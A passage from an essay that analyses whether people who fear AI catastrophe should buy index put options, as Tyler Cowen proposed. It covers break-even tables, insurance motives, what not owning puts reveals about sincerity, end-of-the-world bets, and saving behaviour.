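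But a put can make money without such a large fall, because its owner can sell it before it expires. Consider a one-year put that gives the right to sell $100 of an index for $60. If investors expect 30% volatility, the Black–Scholes formula from the previous section puts its price at about $0.30. (The earlier examples used 20% for the index, but protection against very large falls usually costs more than that figure implies.)

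| What happens to the index | Value of the $0.30 put | Multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change in price, but expected volatility soon jumps to 45% | $1.80 | 6 |
| Falls 30% in six months, and expected volatility rises to 50% | $4.50 | 15 |
| Is down 30% when the put expires | $0 | 0 |
| Is down 50% when the put expires | $10 | 33 |
| Is down 70% when the put expires | $30 | 98 |

Cowen's trade could therefore make money from only moderate alarm, as long as the alarm came within the year and the owner sold the puts at the right time. An owner who waited for a bigger crash could end up with nothing.

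### The break-even calculation

Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $100 in a crash that precedes a catastrophe, roughly what the put above would return after a 70% fall. Write p for the chance of a catastrophe that year, X for the payoff, and w for the fraction of catastrophes that come with enough warning. "Enough" means that there is a crash in which the owner can sell the put and use the money. Leaving out all other crashes, the put breaks even when

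p × w × X = cost

If p is 2%, then 0.02 × w × 100 = 1, so w has to be 50%. A 2% chance every year amounts to an 18% chance over ten years, which many people who worry about AI would consider moderate.

A warning counts only if share prices fall far enough, the exchange can still pay, and the owner has time to use the money. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, w is 51% and the put just breaks even. At 60% each, w is 22% and the buyer gets back only 43 cents for each dollar spent.

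The next table gives the smallest w at which the put breaks even. A dash means the put would lose money on average even if every catastrophe came with a warning.

| Chance of catastrophe in the year | Put pays $20 | Put pays $50 | Put pays $100 | Put pays $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | – | – | – | 100% |
| 1% | – | – | 100% | 50% |
| 2% | – | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
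| 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The calculation so far understates the value of puts, because they also pay off in crashes unrelated to AI. Suppose ordinary crashes return an average of 50 cents for every dollar spent on puts. The AI scenarios then have to return only the other 50 cents. With a 2% chance of catastrophe and a $100 payoff, the required w falls from 50% to 25%.

| Average return from ordinary crashes, per $1 spent | Required w if the put pays $20 | If it pays $50 | If it pays $100 |
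|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | – | 100% | 50% |
| $0.50 | – | 50% | 25% |
| $0.80 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| $1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row assumes that sellers charge only what ordinary crashes cost them, so buyers pay nothing extra for the payout if there is warning of an AI catastrophe. Sellers usually charge more than that, as they do for credit default swaps. The required w is therefore probably above zero, but well below what the simple calculation suggests.

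AI could also cause a disaster that people survive. Even if extinction always came without warning, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that cut share prices by 70% would be enough to cover the put's cost on average. This helps Cowen's case, since people who fear extinction often expect smaller disasters too. But share prices would have to fall further and faster than in the 2008 financial crisis, when the S&P 500 took about 17 months to fall 57%. If the put returned only 15 times its cost, the yearly chance of a disaster would need to be nearly 7%.

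Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI and other global problems, objected that it is hard to know which stocks to short and when. Cowen replied that someone who can't tell which companies would suffer must not think the risk is very widespread. That doesn't follow, because a disaster could hurt nearly every company even if nobody knew which would suffer most. Investors can also buy index puts, which don't require them to pick individual companies.

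Cowen points out that nobody needs a ten-year option. If the yearly risk is steady, a buyer can buy a new one-year put each year and face the same odds each time. Someone who expects the danger to begin in ten years would waste the early premiums, but waiting for clearer signs means paying more once other investors have noticed them. If expected volatility had reached 45%, the $0.30 put would cost $1.80, and it would return only about 17 times that even after a 70% fall.

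### Buying for profit and buying insurance

The break-even calculation is right for someone who only wants a profit. For a buyer who wants insurance, the required w also depends on how useful money would be in a crash. If an extra dollar would be worth twice as much then, perhaps because the buyer had lost a job, the required w in the original example falls from 50% to 25%. If a dollar would be worth half as much because there was little time left to spend it, the required w rises to 100%. Money could be especially valuable in a crash if it could still help prevent the catastrophe, for example by paying for emergency safety work.

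The two purposes also call for different amounts. Someone with $200,000 in an index fund could cover all of it with the $0.30 put for about $600 a year. If the index fell 70%, the fund would be worth $60,000 and the puts would pay another $60,000. Cowen's $5,000 would cover about $1.6 million of shares and pay about $490,000 in the same crash. For this investor, most of the $5,000 would be a bet that a crash is more likely than the put's price implies.

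Cowen notes that someone who buys puts out of savings and dies before cashing them in has not given up any consumption. That answers the objection that the winnings might come too late, but the buyer bears most of the cost if the world survives. After ten uneventful years, they would have spent $50,000 that could have gone towards retirement.

### What not buying puts reveals

Cowen also argues that whether people short the market reveals what they really believe. He suspects that most worriers hold no puts because they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

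How much we can infer about someone's sincerity from their not owning puts depends on how many sincere worriers would buy them. Suppose half the people who say AI might kill everyone believe it, and 2% of the rest own puts for some unrelated reason. If 60% of the sincere ones would buy puts, someone who owns none is only 29% likely to be sincere. If only 10% would, the figure is 48%, close to the original 50%.

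The lower figure seems closer to the truth for most people who fear a catastrophe. Few people trade options, and someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden takeover has little reason to start. The inference is stronger for someone who predicts a series of visible AI disasters within the next few years, because puts should be underpriced if that forecast is right.

Owning puts isn't clear evidence either. Many investors who bought protection in autumn 2026 worried that AI companies would disappoint their shareholders, and someone who feared extinction could have made the same trade.

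In *AI #181*, from August 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagines giving Cowen everything he asked for, with a correct forecast that cybersecurity costs would triple and a portfolio of shorts that gained 500%. He predicts that almost nobody would take the risk of extinction more seriously as a result, and neither would Cowen, who has never specified what result would change his mind. This is a good objection to using the trade as a public test, but it has no bearing on whether the trade would make money.

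Mowshowitz also calls the request an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a standard of proof applied only to opponents. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) that worried people should be eager to supply numbers whether or not anyone else does. He cites an estimate that AI will raise the world's cybersecurity costs by 20%, or $100 billion a year, and considers this modest compared with the anxiety he sees. That increase is less than 0.1% of world output.

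Mowshowitz agrees that such forecasts are useful for building a track record, but thinks they have little to do with the threat he is worried about. He has a point, because the cost of the damage so far is a poor measure of whether developers control their models. Even a break-in that does little damage can be evidence that they don't.

### Bets that pay the worrier first

The economist Bryan Caplan has bet against the end of the world by paying the other side up front, to be repaid with a profit if the world survives. He paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan announced a similar bet with Greg Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026). Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date.

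Both bets are effectively loans. Yudkowsky is paying about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Colbourn, who has less than four years to repay, is paying at least 19%. If Colbourn thought there was a 50% chance of extinction by 2030, he would expect to repay $250 on average. But a bank couldn't collect after extinction either, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to take that loan. Accepting Caplan's terms makes more sense as a fairly cheap ($250) public show of conviction than as an investment.

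Saving less is a more natural response to a belief in doom, but the change would often be too small for anyone to notice. In standard models like the one in the reposted essay, a yearly chance of doom p raises the fraction of wealth people spend each year by p/η, where η measures risk aversion. Someone with $200,000 who believes the yearly chance is 2% would spend an extra $4,000 a year if η is 1, and $1,000 if η is 4. People also have good reason to keep saving in case they survive.

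More extreme beliefs should have more visible effects. Being 99% sure that AI will kill everyone within ten years implies a yearly risk of about 37%. Someone who believes this, with the same wealth and an η of 1, should spend an extra $74,000 a year. If they still pay into a pension as usual, that is a much better reason to doubt their sincerity than the fact that they don't own puts.

Some people who fear a catastrophe make larger sacrifices in their careers. Someone who gives up $50,000 a year in pay to work on AI safety loses ten times Cowen's smaller premium, although they may enjoy the work or gain status. Taking a job at an AI company is less clearly a sacrifice. Yglesias observes that Anthropic's stock-based pay would have been a very good investment.
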